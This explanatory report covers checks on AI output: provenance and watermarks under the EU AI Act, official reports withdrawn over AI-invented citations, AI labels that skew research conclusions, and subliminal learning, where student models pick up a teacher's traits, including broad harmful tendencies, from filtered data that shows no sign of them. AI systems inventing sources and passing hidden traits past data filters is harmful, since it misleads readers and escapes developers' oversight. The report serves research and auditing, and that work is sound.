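In the hand-checked sample, the software counted 45 of the 99 issues as surviving, twice the overall share. This may be because issues cluster. A few commits probably introduced thousands of issues that vanished together when someone deleted or rewrote a file. These issues would lower the overall share more than the share in a sample drawn from a limited number of commits. They count as resolved even if nobody noticed them.

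Google logs both AI-written and human-written code, so Tran and colleagues could compare the two. Liu and colleagues couldn't make that comparison, because commits without a signature may contain AI-written code and signed ones may contain a person's edits. Their study therefore doesn't show whether 22.7% is high or low, or whether issues in human-written code last longer. But it follows each issue over time and covers thousands of projects with different habits, while the Google study covers one company with unusually strict reviews.

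Neither study follows faulty code into other organisations' products. Such tracing is relatively easy for software because programs usually come with a list of the packages they depend on, whereas a consultant who pastes a paragraph into a report leaves no such list.

### Recovering the origin afterwards

If nobody recorded where a text or a piece of code came from, one can try to infer it from the output itself with a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote something. Tran and colleagues note that detectors of AI-written code generalise poorly to models and settings they were not developed on. Models also sometimes reproduce code from their training data, so the same lines could have come from a person or a model.

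Even a perfect detector of AI-written content would be of limited use for tracing errors. By the end of the Google study, it would have flagged more than two-thirds of new code. The medicine company in the example already knows that AI wrote all its summaries, but it needs to know which version wrote each one.

A more reliable approach is to mark the output when the system produces it. One kind of mark is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the content. The AI provider can sign the metadata digitally so that others can detect tampering. But the metadata doesn't carry over when someone copies a paragraph into another document or takes a screenshot of an image.

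The other kind is a watermark, a pattern in the content itself. In one common design for text, the system uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, and slightly favours one half each time it chooses a word. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text contains about 50% of them. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words) with a share s of favoured ones, the number of standard deviations above chance is

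z = 2 × √n × (s − 0.5)

If the detector requires z to be at least 4, it wrongly flags only about one unmarked text in 30,000. If the watermark raises the share of favoured words to 60%, a text needs 400 tokens to reach that threshold. If someone then rewrites half of the words, the share falls to about 55% and the text needs 1,600 tokens. A single reference of 40 tokens reaches a z of only 1.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. A watermark may therefore survive in a long, lightly edited report, but it can rarely be used to identify the source of a single footnote.

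Sometimes people recognise an error's origin from an accidental trace. In May 2025, the Trump administration published a report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies. According to iAfrica, The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the report contained a tag that people often take as a sign of ChatGPT. An author who knows about the tag can delete it in seconds.

### What the EU requires

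Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of many AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. Content from before 2 August needs no label, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026). Companies that breach the requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

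The law does not specify a marking technique. A voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, describes one way to comply. Under the code, most content should carry at least two layers of marking because, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no single technique currently meets the law's four requirements (effective, reliable, robust and interoperable) for content that people may share online. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the exceptions in the code and in the European Commission's guidelines.

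| Output | Marking |
| --- | --- |
| Most images, audio and video | At least two layers, such as signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free-form text | One layer, because plain text can't carry metadata |
| Text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) | No watermark required |
| Source code, data labels, single words, messages between machines | Outside the marking duty |

The last two rows cover much of the output that goes through checkpoints. A data label or a piece of code needs no mark, and a short summary or a reference needs no watermark. The law is meant to keep people from mistaking AI content for something else, and a data label is unlikely to deceive anyone. For the same reason, a mark can meet the duty by showing only that AI produced or altered the content, so a team that wants to find every output from one prompt or version has to keep its own record.

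An optional technique in the code of practice comes closer to such a record. The provider can log its outputs, or store a fingerprint of each one, and later compare a suspect text with what it has stored. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says this requires a registry. Detecting AI content after someone has stripped its marks is also optional, because the available tools don't yet meet the law's standards.

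Organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, a spell check or a quick sign-off isn't enough, and Paul, Weiss adds that publishers need documented workflows to claim the exemption. But once a competent person has reviewed the text, readers might not be told that AI was used, even if the reviewer missed an invented source.

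### Withdrawing what has gone out

South Africa published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and withdrew it later that month. The civil rights group Article One said in a letter that AI had invented at least six of the 67 sources in the policy's bibliography. According to iAfrica, this was the first time a government had formally withdrawn an official document because of AI-invented sources.

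The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had gone in without proper verification. His wording suggests that the ministry was inferring the cause. A provenance record would have shown which citations came from an AI tool, who added them and whether the tool had also drafted any of the policy's text. Without one, the six invented sources cast doubt on the other 61 and on the passages that relied on them, so withdrawing the whole document made sense.

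Withdrawal was also unusually simple in this case because the government was the only publisher, the document was still a draft, and no law or budget depended on it yet. People who had downloaded it could learn from the news that the government had withdrawn it.

The White House handled the children's health report differently. It called the errors "formatting issues" and put a revised version online within hours. But replacing a document without clearly listing the changes makes it hard for people who quoted the first version to tell whether their quotations are affected.

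The consulting firm KPMG had already published a report on AI agents when outsiders checked the report's references. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, found that only five of the 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*. Some of the others were invented, and many garbled the title or author of a real work. GPTZero attributed the errors to AI because a person "would not consistently paraphrase titles, mistake topics for authors" or repeat information across a citation. This is a reasonable inference, but GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and the pattern doesn't show which tool or prompt produced the errors.

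GPTZero argues that KPMG's influence makes news articles, blogs and AI models likely to repeat the report's claims. It didn't count how many have, which would be hard to do. KPMG can correct its own copy, but a public report has no list of recipients, and many who repeat a claim don't link to their source. If the report has become training data for AI models, tracing its claims is even harder.

A publisher can make up for some of this by numbering every version and keeping a notice at the original address that lists what changed. Someone who cited version 1 can then check whether the passage they used is still there. This works only if readers come back and publishers post a notice, and publishers had rarely posted one for the papers in the Lancet audit.

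Some buyers of reports now ask about AI use in advance. After invented citations were found in Deloitte's report on health staffing in a Canadian province, the provincial government changed its contract terms. Bidders must disclose all the ways they intend to use AI, according to iAfrica, and the government can assess the risks at any time before or after it awards the contract. Disclosure at the bidding stage helps, but to find out which footnotes an AI tool filled in, the government would also need the contract to require a record of the work.

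### Suspect output and wrong output

A provenance record can show where output came from, but not whether it is correct. In the medicine example, the record identifies 1,200 suspect summaries, of which 1,140 are correct, so someone still has to compare the doses with the leaflets to find the 60 that are wrong. The record also doesn't rule out errors unrelated to decimal commas in the other 8,800 summaries.

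The Google study shows that whether code was written by AI or by a person can be a misleading sign of its quality. AI-written code would be the better place to start looking for needless copying. But using data at the wrong point in its lifetime can crash a program or make it insecure, and warnings about this were about 40% more common per line in human-written code.

When there are many suspect items, a random sample can show whether a full review is worthwhile. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong doses, finding no confirmed errors in 74 randomly chosen summaries would rule out an error rate of 5% or more among the 1,200. In this example, the reviewers would most likely find a few wrong doses in the first 74 and know they had to check the rest.

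The company also has to decide whether to withdraw all 1,200 summaries while it checks them. If 5% are wrong, 19 out of 20 withdrawals will be unnecessary. Withdrawing them all is still better if leaving one wrong summary in use during the review would do more than 20 times as much harm as withdrawing a sound one. A tenfold overdose easily meets that condition, but a misspelt manufacturer's name doesn't, and the company could correct it in the next edition.

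## Errors that are minor one by one and harmful together

The checks described so far assess outputs one at a time or count the defects in a batch. A batch can pass both kinds of check and still mislead someone who uses it as a whole. The errors may be few but unevenly spread, or every item may be acceptable but too similar to the others.

### A difference that doesn't exist

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether customers in two regions are equally likely to report a safety problem. An AI labeller reads 10,000 complaints from each region and marks those that mention one. The true rate is 10% in both. The labeller finds 90% of the true cases in each region, but wrongly marks 2% of the other complaints from the first region and 8% of those from the second, perhaps because it misreads a local expression.

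| | First region | Second region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases found | 900 | 900 |
| True cases missed | 100 | 100 |
| Other complaints wrongly marked | 180 | 720 |
| Rate according to the labels | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Labels that are right | 97.2% | 91.8% |

Overall, 94.5% of the labels are right, so a checkpoint that allows 10% wrong labels would release the dataset. The researcher would then conclude that safety problems are 50% more common in the second region. The usual margin of error on the 5.4-point gap is 0.9 points, and labelling more complaints would shrink that margin without changing the gap.

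If the labeller had wrongly marked 5% in both regions, its overall accuracy would have been the same, and both rates would have come out at 13.5%, which is too high but would have correctly shown the regions as equal. Evenly spread errors still do some harm because they shrink real differences. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, this labeller would report 13.5% and 22%.

The earlier formula for recovering a true defect rate gives 10% for both regions if the researcher uses each region's own false alarm rate. With the average false alarm rate of 5%, it gives 6.8% and 13.2%, a wider gap than before the correction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased even when accuracy and agreement between labellers are high.

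### Accurate labellers, different answers

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic makes a side effect more likely. The true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, where 0 means no effect. Three imaginary labellers read the records.

| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% of labels flipped at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
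| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second and third labellers are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The least accurate labeller comes slightly closer to the truth than the others, with an estimate of 0.62 that is off by 0.38, while the estimate of 1.43 is off by 0.43.

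They then relabelled the texts from two published studies with eight freely downloadable models. The first study was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 young pupils, whose essays human raters had scored. The original effect size was 0.44, but with AI scores it was between 0.19 and 0.35, depending on the model. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to the original.

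The second study examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The human labels indicated that it does, but labels from two of the eight models reversed the result. Human labels contain errors too, so neither comparison can show which labels were right. But a researcher who had used only one model would not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

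### How often AI labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this on a much larger scale. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human and AI labels. They counted the AI-based conclusion as wrong if the results differed in statistical significance or direction.

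| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B (smallest model) | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Among hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, the first column gives the share where the AI labels showed one. The next two columns cover hypotheses where the human labels did show a difference. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the three columns.

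Larger models missed far fewer real differences, but they produced false ones as often as the smallest model. Random guessing rarely produced a false difference, which suggests that the models' errors follow patterns that sometimes line up with the groups being compared.

Part of the 31% comes from borderline results. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the AI labels give 0.04, the conclusion counts as wrong although little has changed. Error rates approached 70% close to the 0.05 threshold, but they were still substantial far from it. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword such as "economy", and models may be unusually prone to react to such words. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

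Better labels didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions, though. On one task, a model scored 96% on F1, a common measure of labelling quality, and still led to the wrong conclusion for 16% of the hypotheses. Models could also lead to wrong conclusions after passing the alternative annotator test, a statistical test of whether a model can replace human labellers.

A researcher who wants a particular result can easily get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. This is less surprising given that there were about 90 combinations, but the seven best models alone produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers fix the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

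### Subtracting the labeller's bias

A checkpoint can do more than release or hold the labels. If experts check a random sample, the researcher can estimate how far the AI labels are off on average and subtract that from the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea. For an average, the formula is

corrected average = (1/N) × Σ f − (1/n) × Σ (f − y)

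where f is the AI label and y the expert's label. The first sum covers the N items that only the AI system has labelled, and the second covers the n items that both have labelled.

In the complaints example, a marked complaint counts as 1 and any other as 0. If experts also label 500 randomly chosen complaints from each region, separate from the 10,000, they would typically find that the AI labeller wrongly marked 36 in the second region and missed 5. The average error is (36 − 5) / 500, or 6.2 percentage points, and subtracting it from 16.2% gives a corrected rate of 10%. In the first region they would find 9 wrongly marked and 5 missed, an error of 0.8 points, and the corrected rate is again 10%.

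Real samples vary, so the corrected rates have a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

The margin for the second region is 1.96 × √(0.078/500 + 0.136/10,000), or about 2.6 points. The experts' 500 labels alone would also give about 2.6 points.

| | First region | Second region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected rate | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Corrected rate | 10.0% ± 1.6 | 10.0% ± 2.6 |
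| Corrected rate, tuned version | 10.0% ± 1.5 | 10.0% ± 2.0 |
| Expert labels only | 10.0% ± 2.6 | 10.0% ± 2.6 |

In the first region, the AI labels make the 500 expert labels as useful as nearly 1,400 would be alone. In the second, the AI makes so many labelling errors that the basic method gains almost nothing from its labels. With fewer AI-labelled complaints, the method would do worse than using the expert labels alone.

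*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies f by a number λ wherever f occurs in the formula. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI labels, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value here is about 0.8 for the first region and 0.5 for the second. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a good choice of λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the expert labels alone.

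### What the correction needs

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the AI labels are. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the checked items must come at random from the same population as the rest. The AI labeller must also not have learned from the checked items. If the researcher improves the prompt until it does well on the 500 complaints and then uses the same 500 to estimate the error, the error will look too small. In the paper's tests on housing data, this kind of reuse produced confidence intervals that were too narrow.

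Teams often prefer to check the items that look most doubtful. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows this as long as the researcher knows each item's chance of selection and no item's chance is zero. It works in three steps:

1. A statistical model learns to predict the expert's label from the AI label and other information about the document. The researcher splits the documents into parts and makes the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others, which avoids the problem of reuse.
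2. Each document gets an adjusted label. If no expert checked it, this is the prediction g. If an expert did, it is g + (y − g) / π, where π is the document's chance of selection.
3. The researcher runs the planned analysis on the adjusted labels.

Suppose the prediction for a complaint is 1, an expert says 0, and the complaint had a 1-in-20 chance of being selected for expert review. Its adjusted label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. That value is meaningless for a single complaint, but the expert will see only about one in 20 such errors, so the adjustment for this one must also offset the roughly 19 the expert doesn't see.

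In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals calculated from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. Adjusting the labels brought this back to about 95%.

Neither method repairs the individual labels. The 720 wrongly marked complaints are still in the dataset, and anyone who uses it to compare age groups instead of regions needs a new correction. Publishers of AI-labelled datasets can make such corrections possible by including the expert labels and each item's chance of selection.

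Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using expert labels, including design-based supervised learning and a method related to the tuned method. Mixing expert and AI labels without a correction gave false differences in 30–38% of cases. With 100 expert labels, the related method lowered this rate to about the intended 5%. But the corrections missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mix did, by up to 60 percentage points.

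On average, the lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 expert labels and no AI labels. This appears to conflict with the mathematical guarantee, which holds for large samples and a well-chosen λ. With a few hundred expert labels, the researcher has to estimate both the correction and λ from little data, so some of the theoretical gain may disappear. Before relying on AI labels, researchers would do well to calculate the margin of error with and without them.

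The expert labels must also be right. In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) points out that human labellers get tired and change their standards as they go, and cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use AI models for such tasks. If the labellers use AI, the sample measures how far two AI systems disagree.

Hansen proposes a check that needs no human labels. A model writes new texts from the label, and the label counts as valid if these texts resemble the original. Two further tests check that the model can recover the label from its own texts and that different labels lead to different texts. Hansen acknowledges that the check fails if the labelling and the writing have exactly opposite errors, but considers this very unlikely. A milder fault might also go undetected. A model that labels slightly positive news as neutral might also write slightly positive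 news when asked for neutral text, so its texts would match the original despite the wrong label.

### Acceptable one by one, too similar together

Acceptable items can make a poor collection even without uneven errors. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared six AI models' maths problems and comments on pupils' essays with 1,477 problems from a respected American curriculum and 3,021 comments by experienced teachers.

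The researchers first screened every maths problem, including those written by people, to check that it was understandable, solvable and relevant to the unit. The best models did better than people. GPT-5.2's problems were relevant 99.9% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the textbook's, partly because the textbook deliberately includes review exercises from earlier units.

They then compared only the items that had passed. On a measure of shared wording, the AI problems for a unit were 73–136% more alike than the textbook's, depending on the model. The kinds of work they asked for were also narrower:

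| | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems that ask for a computation | 49% | 81% |
| Essay comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Essay comments that supply a correction | 25% | 56% |

In the AI-written set, less than 1% of problems asked pupils to analyse someone's reasoning, and less than 1% asked them to connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph. A teacher checking the worksheet problems one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

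The comparison is somewhat uneven because each request to the models asked for a single problem, while the textbook's authors were planning a whole course. But asking for 20 varied problems at once only lowered the share of computation problems from 81% to 64%, and the rarest kinds stayed about as rare. Some of the added variety came only from changing the numbers. Tan and colleagues measured the material, not what pupils learned from it, so the harm to teaching is plausible but unproven.

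The screening can also reduce variety. The AI judges often rejected the kinds of teachers' comments that models seldom write, such as personal praise or "comma after to". A checkpoint that approves whatever looks typical will remove some sound but unusual items.

### Training on AI output

Losses of variety can build up when developers train models on the output of earlier models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly in this way lose the rare parts of the original data, an effect known as model collapse.

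Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one medical report in 1,000 mentions a rare side effect, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 reports. The probability that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case the model can't learn it from them. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, and the next developer trains on 1,000 of its reports, the probability that the side effect has vanished rises to about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Every remaining report could still be accurate. If models also favour what is typical, as they did with the maths problems, rare cases will disappear faster.

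The later dispute is mainly about whether this happens in practice, since developers usually add AI output to their human data rather than discarding the originals. In the example, the side effect has a 39% chance of returning in each round that includes 500 new human-written reports. Reusing the same 500 protects only the cases they contain. Rare cases can therefore be lost even when mixing in real data prevents collapse, especially if AI output makes up most of the mixture.

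Training on human examples doesn't automatically restore variety either. Tan and colleagues trained two small models on the textbook's problems, and 96% of the acceptable problems the models wrote still involved computing something or constructing something, such as a graph. Larger models or longer training might have given a better result.

### Checking the whole lot

A team can look for these problems by comparing the lot with a reference, such as human-written items or an earlier lot it trusts.

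| Check | What the team compares | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution | The share of each kind of item with the share in the reference | Classifying a sample of items |
| Subgroups | Error rates between groups | A separate expert-checked sample for each group |
| Variety | How alike the items are with how alike the reference items are | Computing, and removing superficial differences |
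| Conclusion | The result with one AI labeller and with another | A second set of labels |

A distribution check often takes little work. With 100 AI-written problems, the share that ask for a computation has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 81% from 49%. Rare kinds of problem take more work, because ruling out a share of 1% or more takes about 300 problems, as it does for defects. Classifier errors also matter more for rare kinds. Tan and colleagues had an AI model classify the problems, and people agreed with it on 88% of a sample. That level of agreement is good enough to establish the gap in computation, but the true share of a kind measured at under 1% could be several times higher.

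In the complaints example, a distribution check would reveal the gap between 10.8% and 16.2% without extra labelling, but only expert labels can show whether the gap is real. If experts check 100 complaints per region, they should find about 3 wrong labels in one region and 8 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500 per region they should find about 14 and 41, which is probably not chance. Checking ten regions this way would take 5,000 checks, or 83 hours at a minute each. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Even if the labeller treats every group alike, twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. It makes sense to test only the few groups that users are most likely to compare.

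Measures of variety are quick to compute, but small changes can inflate them. Tan and colleagues replaced names and numbers with placeholders so that changing the numbers wouldn't make a problem count as new. Even with this change, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems matched the textbook's on both measures of similarity when the prompt asked for variety. Someone still has to decide which differences matter and sort the items accordingly.

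The initial screening also took a lot of labour. People settled 1,616 disagreements among the AI judges about maths problems and overruled the majority in 26% of them. The essay comments produced another 37,056 disagreements, too many for people to read, so another AI model settled those and people reviewed 5,000 of its decisions.

When a dataset serves one main conclusion, rerunning the analysis with a second labeller, as Yang and Wang suggest, is probably the most useful check for the effort. If the result reverses, as it did for Russian television, the team should hold it back until experts have checked a sample. Agreement tells the team less, because the two labellers may share a bias. In the reading trial, for example, all eight models gave estimates that showed a benefit but were lower than the human estimate.

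## Traits that pass through filtered training data

The checks described so far work only if a defect is visible somewhere in the output, even if only when someone compares many items. They can fail when developers train one AI model on another's output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In distillation, those examples come from another model, called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student.

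A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher even if nobody can find any sign of the trait in the training data. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that it differs from model collapse because one round of training is enough and the student needn't get worse at its task.

### Number lists from a model that loves owls

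Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Their best-known experiment had five steps:

1. The teacher received a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loved owls.
2. It continued short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
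4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trained on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, after training, student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Traits also passed through program code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In a more worrying version, students acquired a teacher model's broad tendency towards harmful behaviour from number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

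Two controls suggest that the signal was specific to the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the signal. The effect was also mostly absent when teacher and student came from different base models.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed the original procedure, with 10,000 number lists per dataset and 100 answers to each of 50 questions. They report that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

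### Why numbers can change a favourite animal

A model writes numbers and answers questions about animals using the same weights, the internal values that training adjusts. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a, and the score that determines which numbers it writes is 2a + b.

Raising the teacher's a by 1 raises its number score by 2. The student is trained to match that score, and training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so a rises twice as much as b. A step that closes half the gap sets a to 0.4 and b to 0.2. The student's liking for owls is now 0.4, although its training data contained only numbers.

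In a different model, the liking for owls might be a − 3b. The same step would then change it by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the student would like owls slightly less.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from identical weights, that the teacher takes one small training step, and that the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. If Δθ_T is the change in the teacher's weights and Δθ_S the change in the student's, then

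Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

The student's step goes partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never against it. This holds for any inputs the student trains on, including ones unrelated to the trait.

The supplement to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) outlines the reason. Let J be the table of how much each imitated output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs shift by about J Δθ_T. With a squared-error loss and a small step size ε, the student's step is ε JᵀJ Δθ_T, and therefore

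Δθ_S · Δθ_T = ε × |J Δθ_T|²

A square can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change leaves the imitated outputs unaffected. In the example, J is (2, 1), the teacher's change is (1, 0) and ε is 0.1, which gives 0.1 × 2² = 0.4.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the first small step of fine-tuning, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* warns that later steps may go in a different direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also doesn't establish how much of a trait will pass.

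It also fits the owl experiment only loosely. The student trained on sampled text rather than directly on the teacher's output probabilities, and the teacher had only been given an instruction, so its weights hadn't changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts roughly like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and that the student's weights change to reproduce that push. Traits that the researchers couldn't induce by applying such a push directly, like a love of raccoons, didn't pass to students either.

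Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many training steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, saw only images of random noise and learned to imitate only three spare outputs of the teacher that have nothing to do with digits. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

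The student's steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before. The student's accuracy therefore came from many small changes adding up. This is good evidence for the mechanism in this network, but language models are far larger and train on text.

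### Rewritten sentences that kept their meaning

Number lists are unusual training data, but Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. A teacher instructed to love an animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences many times. An AI judge scored each paraphrase out of 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, they also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal. A second AI judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases it checked.

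Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases and then gave 10,000 answers about its favourite animal. The control students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

| Teacher's favourite | Rise over control, unrelated sentences | Rise over control, sentences hostile to the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
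| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

The most striking result is in the last column, where training on sentences such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing" increased the student models' preference for dolphins. People didn't systematically validate the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may have survived. But a checkpoint that used the same filters would have released this data.

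### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the teacher and student don't strictly need to share a starting model for a trait to pass between them. They used small open models whose developers had varied the starting weights and training data separately. After many runs with different training settings, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 5% of students in that group.

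| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models happens but is usually weak. It was stronger in a few pairs, with a rise of up to 61 points in the third row.

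Some larger transfers between models may happen simply because filters miss subtle traces of meaning. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, teacher models answered everyday instructions, and their preference for something passed to other companies' models even after filters removed references to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later readers of the data could often identify the preference from such traces. A stricter filter might have caught them, whereas the number lists had no meaning to filter.

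Tang and colleagues found one visible clue in number lists: how often the teacher used each number. Artificial lists that matched only these frequencies passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models. A team with a trusted copy of the teacher's base model could check a dataset for shifts in these frequencies. In OLMo models, though, the artificial lists passed on only 5–36%, so normal frequencies would be weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

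### How much this matters in ordinary training

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% without it.

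Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. When they tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, separately for every rank, the peak disappeared and smaller add-ons transferred more of the trait. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. More data strengthened the transfer, and with far more data it occurred even when all the weights were trained.

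LoRA and large datasets are both common, so these results make it hard to dismiss the effect as an accident of one setting. But Feng and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how much can transfer rather than the usual amount. The teachers also had strong instructions and wrote all the training data, while developers usually mix several sources.

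Other experiments come closer to practice. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to count letters and then answered everyday instructions. A student copy trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 points, and by 32.5 points in a variant of the set-up. A control student didn't improve. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that harmful tendencies passed through answers to harmless requests, even after another AI model had filtered out answers that seemed harmful. The effect was weaker when students saw only the teacher's text rather than its full probabilities.

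The risk is therefore most credible when a developer trains a model on the output of another model built from the same base, which is a common way to make new versions. The evidence suggests a much smaller effect when the two models come from different families. Nobody has established how large the effect is in a full commercial training process.

### Attempts to stop the transfer

Rewriting the data may help, but the result depends on which model rewrites it. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the paraphrases carried the trait because the teacher model wrote them. A model from another family would probably be safer, though it could add traits of its own. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues paraphrased only the prompts, and the trait still passed to the student model in many cases (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). Mixing in data from other sources might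 also help, but it appears to have had little direct testing.

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a method they call liminal training, which penalises the student for departing from the base model's predictions and gradually weakens the penalty. They tried it on five open models that learned from step-by-step maths solutions. The probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 points with the penalty. Maths accuracy improved by almost the same amount, 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with the penalty.

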